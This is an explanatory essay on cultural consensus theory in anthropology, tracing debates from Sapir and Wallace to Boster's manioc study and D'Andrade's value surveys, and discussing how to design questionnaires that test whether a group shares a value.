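# Cultural consensus theory and testing whether a group shares a value

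## How anthropologists came to see culture as unevenly shared

Cultural consensus theory is a family of statistical models from anthropology. A researcher asks a number of people the same questions, measures how far their answers agree, and uses the pattern of agreement to estimate the group's shared answers and how closely each person matches them. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder gave the theory its first full mathematical statement and applied it to a general information test and to the classification of diseases in Guatemala. Researchers have since extended it to values, to test whether a population shares one, and some now use it to compare the answers of language models with those of human populations.

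The mathematics of cultural consensus theory grew out of an older argument among anthropologists about what justifies writing that "the Haida believe" something when the evidence is always what particular Haida people have said.

### The informant who speaks for everyone

For much of the early twentieth century, anthropologists assumed that a society has one culture and that any well-placed informant (a survey researcher would say respondent) can report it. Edward Sapir, an American anthropologist and linguist, described this habit in *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* (1932). He wrote that the field worker hopes the informant is close enough to the understandings of his society to report them properly, and so leaves the informant out of the method. Many general statements in the monographs of the time rested on the word of one person or a few people.

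For some facts, relying on one informant does no harm. Sapir's example was the division of the Haida, on the Pacific coast of Canada, into two descent groups, the Eagles and the Ravens, whose members had to marry into the opposite group. Any ordinary Haida could have told an anthropologist that, much as any American could say that the United States has a president. Sapir's other example was the published cosmology of the Bella Coola, also of British Columbia, which has five worlds stacked one above another. No neighbouring people had anything much like it, and Franz Boas, who recorded it, learned it from a single person. It might be standard Bella Coola religion, one person's fantasy, or one person's elaboration of something simpler that everybody believed. The testimony would read the same in all three cases, so listening more carefully to the same informant would not have shown which was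 true.

Field workers knew about the danger, and Sapir says they generally tried to check what one person told them. A few went further. In his nineteenth-century report on the Omaha of Nebraska, James Owen Dorsey printed his informants' disagreements, describing a custom and then noting that another man denied it. But one theory of culture made such disagreement look unimportant. Alfred Kroeber, one of the leading American anthropologists of the period, treated culture as "superorganic", a level of reality above individuals that does not reduce to what any of them do. On this view, it hardly matters which individual describes the culture. Sapir had already replied to him in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), agreeing that social tradition differs from biological heredity but objecting that Kroeber had taken the point further than was warranted.

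Two public disagreements between ethnographers (anthropologists who live among a people and write a description of them) brought the issue into the open. Margaret Mead went to Samoa in 1925, and her *Coming of Age in Samoa* described an easy adolescence with a relaxed attitude to sex before marriage. Derek Freeman's *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983) described strict discipline, rivalry and a high value on girls' virginity. Robert Redfield portrayed the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in the 1920s as cooperative and fairly contented. Oscar Lewis went there in the 1940s and described poverty, quarrels and distrust.

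Two observers can differ about a uniform people, so these cases don't prove that Samoans or Tepoztecans disagreed among themselves. The observers also worked in different decades. Mead had talked mostly with adolescent girls, while Freeman had talked a good deal with chiefs. Redfield later remarked that he had been asking what the villagers enjoyed and Lewis what they suffered from. The two books on each place give readers no good way to choose between these explanations, which is why Romney and colleagues cite both disputes. They suspected that anthropologists underestimate how much the ethnographer selects and shapes the material, and they wanted an explicit criterion for when an anthropologist may claim to know what a group thinks.

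Other researchers doubted the informants themselves. H. Russell Bernard and his coauthors compared what people remembered about their dealings with others against records of those dealings, and found that about half of what they remembered was wrong. In *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of her former teacher, Weller (2024) recounts that Romney and his colleagues responded by showing that the errors were predictable. When asked about one occasion, people tended to describe the usual pattern. Since anthropologists normally want to know the usual pattern, Romney could keep using informants as a source of evidence, provided he stopped treating any one of them as reliable.

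### Whether a society needs its members to be alike

Sapir's own doubts went beyond the reliability of testimony. In *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* he located culture in the interactions of specific people and in the meanings each of them takes away. He called the anthropologist's concept of culture "something of a statistical fiction". He imagined two neighbours, both called John Doe, registered in the same municipal ward. The first owns a house there, pays taxes on it and knows several of the officials, so the ward is real to him. The second doesn't know that the town has wards. On this one matter, Sapir thought, the two men differ in culture as much as an Italian and a Turk.

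Two years later, in *The Emergence of the Concept of Personality in a Study of Cultures* (1934), he put it more bluntly: "As he changes his informant, his culture necessarily changes." As a test, he proposed attributing everything in a published description of a community to one known member. Each statement might be true of that person in some sense, but the whole would be absurd as an account of how he or she sees the world. He argued that large parts of a culture belong only to certain individuals, and that things one person is well aware of are missing for the next. To measure this gap, he outlined a study that would follow a child from birth to about the age of ten and then ask how much of the group's official culture meant anything to the child.

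Sapir was making two claims here. The first is that people know different things, which a list of questions can detect quite well. The second is that people who would give the same answer may mean different things by it. He allowed that even the Eagles and the Ravens could have a different significance for different Haida. Counting matching answers can't detect such differences. This objection still applies to any consensus test of a value, since two people can both endorse "respect for elders" and have quite different conduct in mind.

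A generation later, Anthony F. C. Wallace asked whether it matters if people differ. His *Culture and Personality* contrasted two views of society. In the first, which he called the replication of uniformity, the task is to explain how each generation passes the same beliefs and motives on to its children. In the second, the organisation of diversity, people have different habits and motives from the start, and anthropologists need to explain how they still manage to live together as a society.

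The first picture rests on a belief that Wallace (1961) called one of its "most hoary assumptions", that a society will fall apart unless its members share motives. He found several writers who held it. Durkheim had made social integration depend on common sentiments. Erich Fromm thought that most members of a culture must share a core of character for the culture to continue, and a well-known essay on what any society needs to function listed a "shared, articulated set of goals". Mead went furthest and came close to treating a mixed culture, such as that of the United States, as itself a cause of illness.

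Wallace replied that people need to be able to predict one another, which requires much less than being alike. A bus driver who wants wages and a passenger who wants to get to work can cooperate every morning without knowing or sharing each other's reasons, as long as each can count on what the other will do. In a later essay, *Perceptions of Order and Richness in Human Cultures*, Wallace again tied organisation to orderliness, by which he meant predictability.

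If Wallace was right, a community could look exactly the same from outside whether or not its members held the values its institutions express. The common inference that members must hold those values because the community holds together, obeys its rules and keeps its institutions going would therefore be invalid. Smooth cooperation shows that people's expectations of one another are compatible. To find out whether they share a value, researchers have to ask them individually.

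### Knowledge as something a population divides up

Sapir and Wallace left open how much of a culture its members share. John Roberts and Roy D'Andrade brought the amount of sharing closer to something measurable by describing culture as information. Romney and colleagues quote both at length and built directly on their work. In 1964, Roberts proposed viewing any culture as an "information economy", in which people receive or create information, store it, pass it on, use it and sometimes lose it. People store most of this information in their heads, and Roberts thought it safe to say that no tribal culture has an inventory small enough for one brain to hold.

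In 1981 D'Andrade, who had worked with Romney in Mexico and at Stanford, tried to estimate a rough upper limit on how much one person can know. To learn ten million separate items, or chunks, by the age of twenty, a person would have to learn more than one every waking minute (twenty years contain about seven million waking minutes, at sixteen hours a day). D'Andrade called a society's whole stock of knowledge an information pool. It includes what a desk or a theorem is, how to make one and how it should be used. Since nobody can learn the entire pool, every society has what he described as a major division of labour in who knows what.

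D'Andrade's assumption changes how ethnographers interpret disagreement among informants. If a man cannot name the plants in his wife's garden, the older assumption implies that he is a poor informant and the ethnographer should find a better one. On D'Andrade's assumption, he is a normal member of a society in which knowing plants is someone else's job, and his ignorance is part of a regular pattern in the culture.

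Theodore Schwartz and Marc Swartz took the distributive view further, in somewhat different directions. Schwartz (1980), in *Socialization As Cultural Communication*, argued that culture has a "distributive locus", meaning that it is found in populations of individuals. His example was anthropology itself, a culture that had never arrived at one doctrine and consisted of a structure of commonality and difference among its members. On this view, the differences are part of the culture, so a report of only the points on which all anthropologists agree would leave out most of anthropology. Swartz, who compared family life in several societies and later worked among the Swahili of Mombasa, was more interested in how a belief can govern people who do not hold it. He explained this by the social positions people occupy. A patient, for example, need not know any medicine, only that the doctor does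 and that patients are expected to follow advice.

The term "distributed culture" covers several positions, whose proponents would interpret the same survey differently. Suppose a survey finds that only a third of a village can state the rules of inheritance. D'Andrade could call that ordinary specialisation. Swartz would want to know whether the other two thirds defer to that third. Schwartz would want to record the whole spread of answers, and Sapir might doubt that the rules exist apart from particular villagers' understandings of them. None of them would decide from the percentage alone whether the rules are part of the village's culture.

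If culture is too large for one person to know, as Roberts and D'Andrade held, it is also too large for one questionnaire, so a researcher has to sample a coherent piece of it. Romney and colleagues took their idea of a coherent piece from Kroeber, who had written about subsystems of connected knowledge, such as plough agriculture or the alphabet, that can spread from one society to another as a unit. Such a piece is a cultural domain, a coherent topic on which a researcher can ask a series of comparable questions. Examples include kinship terms, illnesses and their symptoms, and the duties of children to their parents. Roberts and his collaborators had studied the domains of tennis, eight-ball pool and women's trapshooting, and found that the people who take part in each use a closely shared code for what happens in it. Members of a culture can therefore share little of it as a whole but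 much of one domain, at least among those who take part in that domain.

### Boster's manioc gardens

James Boster's study of how people name manioc (cassava), a root crop, did the most to connect agreement with knowledge. He worked among the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people of northern Peru who grow and name many varieties of manioc. He led informants through gardens, stopped at each growing plant and asked in Aguaruna what kind of manioc it was. Then he compared the names that different people had given to the same plants.

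The answers varied systematically. Women agreed with other informants more than men did, as expected where tending manioc is women's work. Women of the same kin or residential group resembled each other more than unrelated women did. *Ethnobotanical Change Among the Hotï*, a later study of plant knowledge elsewhere in South America, describes Boster's result as a single shared model of manioc naming, with departures that varied by sex, individual expertise, kinship and residence. Expertise in turn was associated with age, social standing and schooling.

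Boster concluded that informants who agreed more with the others knew more about manioc. Romney and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an example about tennis. If players and people who have never played answer the same questions about the game, the players will give nearly the same answers as each other because they all draw on the same rules. The others have to guess, so their answers will vary more. A researcher who knew nothing about tennis could therefore identify the players from the agreement alone.

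But agreement could in principle come from something other than knowledge, and Boster had a second piece of evidence that it came from knowledge. He repeated the naming task with the same people and compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. Those who had agreed most with the group the first time were also the most consistent with themselves. That fits the idea that they knew the names, because people who guess tend to guess differently the second time and so should disagree both with themselves and with everyone else. It also counts against the possibility that the low scorers mostly had private naming systems, since such people would have disagreed with the group but repeated their own answers.

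The retest doesn't rule out shared guessing. If everyone who was unsure gave the name of the most common variety, they would agree with one another and repeat their answers on the retest, so they would look like experts on both measures. Boster's pattern by sex and kinship makes it unlikely that such guessing fully explains the agreement on manioc names, but it remains a concern wherever a question has an obvious safe answer, as many questions about values do.

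Another limit is that agreement measures how well someone can state the group's answers, which may not match what they can do. Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues used consensus analysis to score what 43 Tsimane' people in three Bolivian villages knew about how to make an arrow or a bag, and then measured how skilfully they made one. They found no association between the two, but the sample was small and they do not rule out a real link.

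Boster's study illustrates two terms on which the rest of the theory depends. The consensus answers are the group's answers, as a researcher estimates them from the pattern of agreement. For the Aguaruna, they are the group's names for each plant. An informant's competence is how well that person knows these answers. Answers are correct by the group's standards, so a botanist who classified the plants differently would score low. The term "competence" is misleading when the questions concern values, because the score then reflects only how closely someone agrees with the group, and a dissenter with excellent reasons would still score low.

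### How much agreement is enough

If culture is unevenly distributed, researchers need to decide how much agreement makes an answer the group's. Requiring unanimity is too strict, since the Aguaruna would then have hardly any manioc names. Accepting the most common answer is too lax. Weller points out that an answer that leads without a strong majority is hard to interpret, because the group may have no preferred answer or may contain subgroups that prefer different ones. Counting everyone's answer equally also ignores differences in knowledge, so a man who is guessing gets as much weight as the woman who planted the garden.

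The formal model of 1986 gives more weight to informants who agree more with the others. This is obviously circular, because the model uses knowledgeable members to determine the group's answers but identifies those members by their agreement with the group. The circularity seems harmless for manioc, since there is good reason to think that the Aguaruna have one set of names and that some people know it better than others. There is no such assurance for values, which D'Andrade himself later studied. A town split over the duties of children to their parents may have one view that some people know better than others, or it may have two views. A method that assumed a single view would treat the smaller camp as poor informants.

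## Stating what it means for a group to share a value

A town that seems split over what children owe their parents may have one view or two. A researcher who wants to find out which has to decide first what having a view would amount to. "People here value looking after their parents" sounds like a single claim, but it can be any of four:

- Most members hold the value. Asked about themselves, they say that it matters to them.
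- Members rank the value alike. They give it about the same place among the other things they care about.
- Members agree that people here expect it. Whatever they privately think, they give the same account of what someone in this group ought to do.
- The group's institutions support the value. Laws, jobs, family roles or ceremonies reward people who act on it and penalise people who don't.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose most adults in a town say that the duty to bring an ageing parent into one's own home matters to them, but some rank it above everything else and others rank it well below their jobs and their children's schooling. They rarely discuss it, so each has a different idea of what the neighbours expect, and the pension and housing rules are designed for old people who live alone. This town shares the value only in the sense that most people there hold it.

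In another town, everyone ranks the duty last in a list of ten, and hardly anyone thinks it matters. The residents have no common idea of what their neighbours expect, and no law covers the duty. A researcher could truthfully report that their rankings agree perfectly, but readers would be badly wrong to conclude that the town values the duty.

Elsewhere, people might all agree that a decent son or daughter takes the parents in, and know what people say about those who don't. Yet most of them might privately prefer a good care home and differ over how much the question matters to them. Nothing official backs the rule. In another place, an old statute might give the family house to whichever child takes in the parents, although few residents care about the duty or have heard of the statute.

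The statute is the least clear-cut of these cases. D'Andrade thought that a norm exists only where everyone in the relevant group knows about it and knows that the others know. On that view, a rule that nobody recognised would not be a working institution, so somebody has to expect the behaviour. But only the lawyers and court officials might expect it, while the rest of the town has no opinion.

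### D'Andrade's puzzle

D'Andrade encountered these distinctions in his own data. Ethnographers describe large differences in values between cultures, but the differences measured with questionnaires are rather small. D'Andrade (2008) tried to explain why in a study of American, Japanese and Vietnamese values. The Vietnamese in his sample lived in the United States. He gave each person 328 items, such as "having peace and quiet" and "being one of the elite", and asked how important each was to them personally, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Everyone answered in their native language, and translators translated the Japanese and Vietnamese versions back into English to catch changes of meaning.

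He then ran a principal components analysis, which looks for a few dimensions along which people's ratings vary together. Analyzing each group separately and all three together produced nearly the same three dimensions. One ran from individualism (sexual freedom, a life of adventure) to collectivism (preserving the family name, defending one's country), another from altruism to self-interest, and the third from industry to leisure. Together they accounted for only slightly more than 10% of the variation in the ratings.

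The groups' ratings of the individual items were almost identical too. The Japanese result was the hardest to believe. Ruth Benedict, Chie Nakane and other ethnographers had documented tight solidarity and strong social control in Japanese schools, firms and university departments, yet D'Andrade's Japanese respondents scored only slightly higher on collectivism than the Americans. (The Vietnamese result is easier to explain away, since people who have emigrated may have picked up American values or may have been unusual to begin with.)

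D'Andrade considered two explanations. One was that cultures agree on abstract values but disagree about what counts as an instance of them. In the American conflict over abortion, both sides value life but disagree about whether ending a pregnancy destroys a life of the relevant kind, and each accuses the other of having bad values. This is close to Sapir's worry that two people can give the same answer and mean different things by it. D'Andrade thought this explained much of the difference between cultures, but not the Japanese case.

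He proposed that people in Japan live in two worlds of value, one personal and one institutional. *Cultural Values*, a set of university lecture notes that draws on his book, quotes his definition of institutionalised values as "collectively agreed upon value criteria that apply to role performance". Doctors, for example, are supposed to care about helping patients and not just about money. Colleagues will disapprove of a doctor who neglects patients for profit, and the doctor may lose the licence to practise, whether or not he feels the value strongly. A person can therefore live under collectivist institutions without personally rating collectivist values highly. The notes mention a conflict of this kind among Vietnamese immigrants, between their own drive to achieve and their obligations to the family.

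To find institutionalised values, D'Andrade instead had American undergraduates rate how important 43 values were for each of twelve roles, including doctor, mother, employee and friend, and for "self" and "typical American". Each role had 20 raters. Some values, such as being honest and working hard, mattered about equally in every role. The importance of seventeen others varied by role. The students thought that parents should be collectivist and altruistic, and that a business person should be almost purely self-interested. They placed themselves near the middle on both collectivism and altruism, and described the typical American as self-interested.

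The students agreed about the roles to a fair degree. The reliability of the average ratings (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1) was .97 for a typical role. The reliability of an average depends on the number of raters, n, and on the mean correlation between pairs of them, r:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If D'Andrade calculated alpha across raters, as his defence of the small sample suggests, an alpha of .97 with 20 raters corresponds to an average correlation of about .62 between pairs of students. That is solid agreement for a topic with no answers to look up.

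In an essay published in 2018, D'Andrade called his original questionnaire a tactical error. He had thought of values mainly as part of personality, asked people what mattered to them personally, and treated the answers as evidence about their cultures. Even once he separated personal values from cultural ones, a researcher couldn't easily tell from a high rating which kind the respondent was rating. He therefore reserved "cultural value" for institutionalised values, whether or not people have also internalised them.

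He also argued that a large society contains many settings, which he called lifeworlds, each with its own values. His example was the trading floor of the bank Salomon Brothers in the 1980s, where traders admired enormous bets and bullied their juniors, though at home with their families they presumably valued love and care. Anyone who claims that American institutions value competition therefore needs to say which institutions they mean.

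D'Andrade's solution is plausible, but it comes close to making the ethnographers right by definition, because any difference they described that doesn't show up in personal ratings must then be in the institutions. The role questionnaire was about American roles, so it can't show that Japanese institutions are more collectivist. Testing that would require asking the same questions about a Japanese employee or a Japanese daughter, and the answers might match the American ones.

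### How much value priorities differ between countries

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, reported much the same finding about personal values from 63 nations as D'Andrade did from his three samples, so his finding does not depend on those samples. (This is the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, not Theodore Schwartz, the anthropologist who placed culture in populations of individuals.) Their respondents rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for "opposed to my principles" to 7 for "of supreme importance". Schwartz and Bardi combined most of the items into ten types. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54.

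Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people close to oneself, came first in all three sets of averages. In the 13 national samples, self-direction and universalism (social justice, equality) tied for second place. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed, and power came last. Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ratings of the ten types with the average of the other nations. The mean correlation was .92 for the national samples, .90 for the teachers and .91 for the students. Chile had the lowest correlation of the 13 national samples, at .80.

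Africa was the main exception. African teachers correlated at .80 on average with the worldwide pattern and African students at .73, though the African samples resembled one another closely (.92 and .94). All the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate several of the ten value types. Schwartz and Bardi suspected that unreliable answers partly explained the poor fit, but they took the ordering to be real because it also appeared in the other African samples.

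These correlations are between national averages, which can correlate highly even when individuals barely agree. Suppose that everyone shared a faint common pattern, so that the ratings of two people picked at random correlated at only .05. The formula for D'Andrade's students still gives a correlation of about .91 between the averages of two samples of 200 people, because the individual differences cancel out. The real agreement between individuals may well be higher than .05, but a correlation of .92 between national averages can't establish that it is. It therefore can't establish that people the world over, or even the members of any one nation, rank values alike.

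Two groups can also differ even when their average ratings correlate highly. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at .93, but the groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types. For instance, the teachers gave more weight to tradition and security, and the students gave more to hedonism and stimulation.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, asked how much value priorities vary across countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three datasets, each of which measured values differently: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries. The first used the same survey as the 2001 study, but the other two used different questionnaires and samples of the general population,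 so they serve as a partial replication.

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. People in most places agreed that values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important. A value distinguishes national cultures only if people agree about it within each country and differ over it between countries. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture's system of shared meaning. Other European survey data are consistent with these findings. National averages on Schwartz's value dimensions lie much less than two standard deviations apart, so the populations overlap considerably.

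If the people in a village all say that they value helping those close to them, the village shares that value, but so does nearly everywhere else, so a researcher learns little about the village's culture from their agreement. Schwartz and Bardi recommended comparing any group with the worldwide average before calling a value characteristic of it. Many claims that a group values something are implicit comparisons, and anyone who makes one should say who the group is being compared with.

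Schwartz and Bardi revived the assumption that Wallace had attacked when they explained why the averages agree. They suggested that groups need cooperative relations among their members, and that people who have internalised the right values do not need constant supervision. Benevolence would then come first because group life depends on it most. They presented this as a plausible theory without definitive evidence. Wallace could have accepted the survey results and still replied that predictable behaviour is enough for a society to function.

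### Whether values are only preferences

Romney and colleagues wrote that their model assumes "a shared belief system, not idiosyncratic preferences", which is a reason to doubt that it applies to values at all. Suppose a hundred people say whether they prefer tea or coffee, and eighty choose tea. A model that estimates the group's correct answer will give tea as the answer and treat the coffee drinkers as people who didn't know it, even though they know what they like.

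The trouble comes from what Romney and colleagues call the assumption of common truth, which is that each question has one correct answer, the same for every informant. If that holds, any two informants' answers should correlate positively, apart from sampling error, because each informant knows part of the same set of answers. People with firm opposing views break the assumption because, in the model's terms, they "know" wrong answers. Romney and colleagues found that the method works poorly with such people, but thought this was probably a good feature. A coherent culture in which everyone had a private view of everything made no sense to them, since its members could not even agree on what words meant. They left preference data to other kinds of model.

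Many of the things questionnaires call values would fall under that exclusion. D'Andrade's 328 items included sleeping and watching television, and how much these matter to someone is a personal preference, like a taste for tea, rather than shared knowledge. Other items are harder to classify. *Cultural Values* quotes D'Andrade's view that when people call something very important to them, they combine enjoyment, obligation, moral rightness and desire in a single judgement. If he is right, a person's rating of "maintaining old traditions" reflects both private liking and knowledge of what one is supposed to care about, in unknown proportions.

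A value question meets the model's condition when respondents have learned their answers from a common standard, so that a person can be wrong about that standard. For example, a newcomer filling in the questionnaire could ask a neighbour whether parents in the community may slap a child who answers back, and other neighbours could say whether his answer was correct. A question about how much she values adventure does not meet the condition, because no neighbour could tell her the answer.

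Questions about child discipline pass this test. In a study that Romney and colleagues summarise, Weller, Romney and Orr (1986) examined values about which discipline techniques are appropriate. They estimated the group's consensus, scored how closely each individual matched it, and used the scores to predict whether families used corporal punishment. Romney and colleagues cite this among their evidence that the method measures something real. It is useful evidence, because the score came from a questionnaire and the thing it predicted was conduct at home. (A high score meant only closeness to the group's standard, whether or not the standard was a good one.)

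The discipline questions also differ from the tea question because each respondent judges a series of techniques against one standard, appropriate treatment of a child. Someone who has learned most of this standard should give the group's answer for most of the techniques. A taste for tea doesn't imply further answers that other tea drinkers could confirm.

The objection therefore rules out some value questions but not others, and the answers people give can help somewhat in telling them apart. Romney and colleagues say that when data violate the assumptions, the topic may not be culturally defined, the informants may not share knowledge of it, or something else may have gone wrong. Inferring a shared standard from agreement is less secure, because people's preferences can happen to coincide. Nearly everyone prefers comfort to pain, for example, without having learned it from others. A shared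 standard would produce strong agreement, but a researcher still needs some other reason to think that the standard exists.

### Own views and views of the community

An own-view question asks what the respondent values, as in "Should a daughter give up her job to nurse her father?" A community-view question asks what the respondent thinks people in the group value or expect, as in "Would most people here say that she should?" Community-view questions fit the consensus model better, because there is a fact about the community that the respondent may or may not know. The two kinds of question can give different results, so researchers can't always use whichever is easier to ask.

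Most members of a group can hold a view while underestimating how many others hold it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who met in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. The men reported anonymously on a phone whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home", and 87% did. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

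A national online survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages gave similar results, with 82% agreeing and 92% guessing too low. To check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of the online respondents only how many statements on a list they supported. Some lists included the statement about women working and others did not, so the researchers could estimate support for it from the difference in the average count, without learning any individual's answer. The estimate was 80%. They also asked respondents what they thought other men truly believed, rather than how those men had answered, and got nearly the same guesses.

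The three-quarters of men who guessed too low were not necessarily far off. When 87% of a group agree with something, there is far more room to guess low than high, and a man who guessed 80% would count as having underestimated. *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms* (2023), a press report, says the men believed that most of their peers opposed women working, which the three-quarters figure alone doesn't establish.

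The men's behavior after learning the true figure is better evidence that the misperception mattered. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of them how many in their session had agreed, then offered everyone a choice between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women to jobs. The service was chosen by 23% of the men who weren't given the figure, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6%) and to have interviewed for one (up 5 points from 1%). The study was too small to detect a change in employment. The later figures rely on the husbands' reports, and 24% of the original sample had dropped out.

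Women responded to the same information. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and doing better-paid interviews in shopping malls. Of those who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% took the mall job. Hearing the national figure of 82% raised the share by 15 percentage points.

The four claims apply unevenly to the Riyadh men. Most of them thought women should be allowed to work, but they did not know that most others agreed, so this could hardly have been a shared expectation. Institutions leaned against it. Saudi law required a male guardian's permission for a woman to take a job until 2011, and many firms kept asking for it afterwards. Nobody asked the men to rank the matter against their other values. The statement "Young Saudi men value women's freedom to work" is therefore accurate about their private opinions but misleading about how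 they expected one another to react.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it. Bursztyn and colleagues mention an American case from 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Hanel (2018) gives the general finding in the title of *The perception of family city and country values is often biased*. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, Saudi men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives made only small errors about other men's opinions, while those who rarely discussed it made very large ones. If silence sustains the error, a community-view question is least likely to reveal what people privately think about the subjects they avoid discussing.

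This creates a problem for a consensus test that uses only community-view questions. Suppose that everyone in a town privately thinks it acceptable to put a parent in a care home, but believes that the neighbours would condemn it. If a researcher asks what people here think, the townspeople will agree almost perfectly that people here condemn it. This consensus answer correctly describes what they expect from one another but is wrong about what any of them thinks. People who knew what the townspeople believe about one another would match the consensus best, and someone who had guessed their private views would score badly. Own-view questions would reveal the mistake, provided that the townspeople trusted the researcher enough to answer honestly.

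## Choosing the questions and the respondents

A researcher who wants to know what the town thinks about ageing parents could ask each question twice, once about the respondent's own view and once about the neighbours' view, and analyse the two sets of answers separately. Before writing the questions, she has to choose the cultural domain they will cover. It should be narrow enough that someone who knows the group's answers to some of the questions will probably know its answers to the rest. "Family values" is likely to be too wide, since a man may know exactly what people expect of a son but have little idea what they expect at a wedding. "What grown children owe their parents" is closer to the right size.

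The formal model of 1986 goes further and assumes that all the questions are equally difficult, so an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that even fairly large departures from this assumption did little damage to the results. They still warned against relying heavily on the answer to any single question, because they knew of no way to prove that a particular item belongs in the domain. They were more confident about a set of Guatemalan data in which each informant had answered the same question, whether it was contagious, about every disease on a list. Value questions can follow the same pattern. For example, a researcher could list things that a grown child might do for a parent, such as phoning every day or paying for a nurse, and ask whether a son or daughter ought to do each one.

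### Taking the items from members of the group

Researchers usually build that list by free listing, in which members of the group name everything they think belongs to the topic. The researcher's own ideas are a poor source, because respondents can only agree or disagree about what is on the list. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) examined how many interviews free listing takes, using 28 sets of free lists from a total of 1,147 interviews on topics ranging from fruit to the characteristics of a good team leader.

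Answers varied much more on the topics closest to values than on fruit. Thirty-three people named 62 fruits between them, and 97% of the people mentioned apples. Thirty-six people named 151 characteristics of a good team leader, and only a third mentioned the most common one, being a good listener. Weller and colleagues estimated that an interviewer would need 78 people before the next person would be expected to add at most one new characteristic, compared with 15 people for fruit.

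A questionnaire needs to cover only the ideas that many people have. Ten interviews collected 95% of the most salient ideas (roughly, those that the most people mentioned) when people listed everything they could think of, but only 53% when each person gave three answers. Asking "What else?" and reading people's earlier answers back to them therefore helps. Minority views take a few more interviews to find, but a questionnaire that leaves out what bothers the minority will show more agreement than there is. If one person in five would mention a view, 14 independent interviews have about a 95% chance of turning it up.

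Free lists will still miss whatever people avoid saying aloud, which may include views most of them hold, as with the Saudi men who rarely discussed women's work. But importing a list from elsewhere can be worse. Van Oudenhoven, de Raad and colleagues (2014), in *Are virtues national, supranational, or universal?*, compared the virtues that 2,908 university students in 14 nations thought important. They first asked which personal characteristics the students would like to practise in daily life, then gave everyone the same list of 15 virtues, drawn from earlier interviews and surveys in the Netherlands. Honesty was among the ten most common free answers in all 14 nations, and kindness in ten of them, but neither was on the list. The list did include reliability and helpfulness, which overlap with them, but students could not use it to say that honesty mattered most.

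### How many questions, and in what balance

Consensus analysis compares two people's answers across all the questions, so a short questionnaire measures agreement poorly however many people fill it in. Weller's 2007 guide to the method recommends at least twenty questions. Gatewood (2014), in *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue*, thought that researchers should generally have more. If two people each know half of the group's answers, their answers should correlate at about .25 (.5 × .5). With only twenty ratings, the answers of two people who have nothing in common would often correlate that highly by chance, since chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about .23. Gatewood calculated that a single correlation of .25 is statistically significant only with at least 45 ratings or ranked items, or 53 true-false questions. With four-option multiple-choice questions,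 23 are enough, because two people who are guessing are less likely to choose the same answer.

He considered these figures too strict, since an analysis averages over many pairs of people, so he also simulated 30 respondents who had an even chance of knowing each answer. He analysed their first 6 questions, then the first 12, and so on up to 30. The average agreement hardly changed, but the figures for particular people and pairs varied widely with few questions and began to settle between 24 and 30, so he proposed about 30 as a minimum. A common index of consensus, the size of the largest pattern of agreement divided by the size of the second largest, rose almost in step with the number of questions, so a long questionnaire reaches a given threshold more easily than a short one. Ten simulated runs at one level of knowledge are weak evidence for a rule, but on a contested topic 30 questions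 is a safer target than 20. Asking the same question in different words doesn't help, because it only counts the same agreement again.

The list also needs some questions to which the group's answer is no. As a rule of thumb, the group should answer yes to between 30 and 70 per cent of the questions. If the right answer were always yes, someone who agrees with whatever an interviewer suggests would look like the best-informed respondent. Later models estimate this tendency for each person. One-sided lists also distort correlations, which measure whether two people's answers go up and down together. If the group's answer never changes, two informants who each know half of the answers will correlate at about zero instead of .25. Gatewood advised writing items in pairs with opposite wordings, or reversing the scoring of some items afterwards. Rankings don't need this, since every ranking has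 a top and a bottom.

### When everyone can tell good from bad

Adding acts that everyone condemns is the easiest way to balance a list of questions, but a bad one for studying values. Suppose the researcher has fifteen things that good sons and daughters do and needs some questions that people will answer with no. She adds stealing from one's parents, hitting them and leaving them without food. Everyone approves of the first fifteen and condemns the rest, so agreement looks very high. But she has learned only that the townspeople can tell good treatment from bad, which strangers could do just as well.

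A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Respondents rate 20 items from 1 to 7. Ten are plainly good and get an average of 6, and ten are plainly bad and get an average of 2. Within each ten, a person's ratings vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and this variation has nothing to do with anyone else's. No two people therefore share any priorities at all. Every item's average lies 2 points from the overall mean of 4, so the contrast between good and bad contributes a variance of 2² = 4, while personal priorities contribute 1. The expected correlation between two people is the shared part of the total:

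r = 4 / (4 + 1) = .80

That is higher than the average correlation of .69 that Romney and colleagues found among Guatemalans who agreed closely about which diseases are contagious. Two bad items among eighteen good ones would still produce a correlation of about .59. If the researcher removes the two bad items, the correlation falls to zero.

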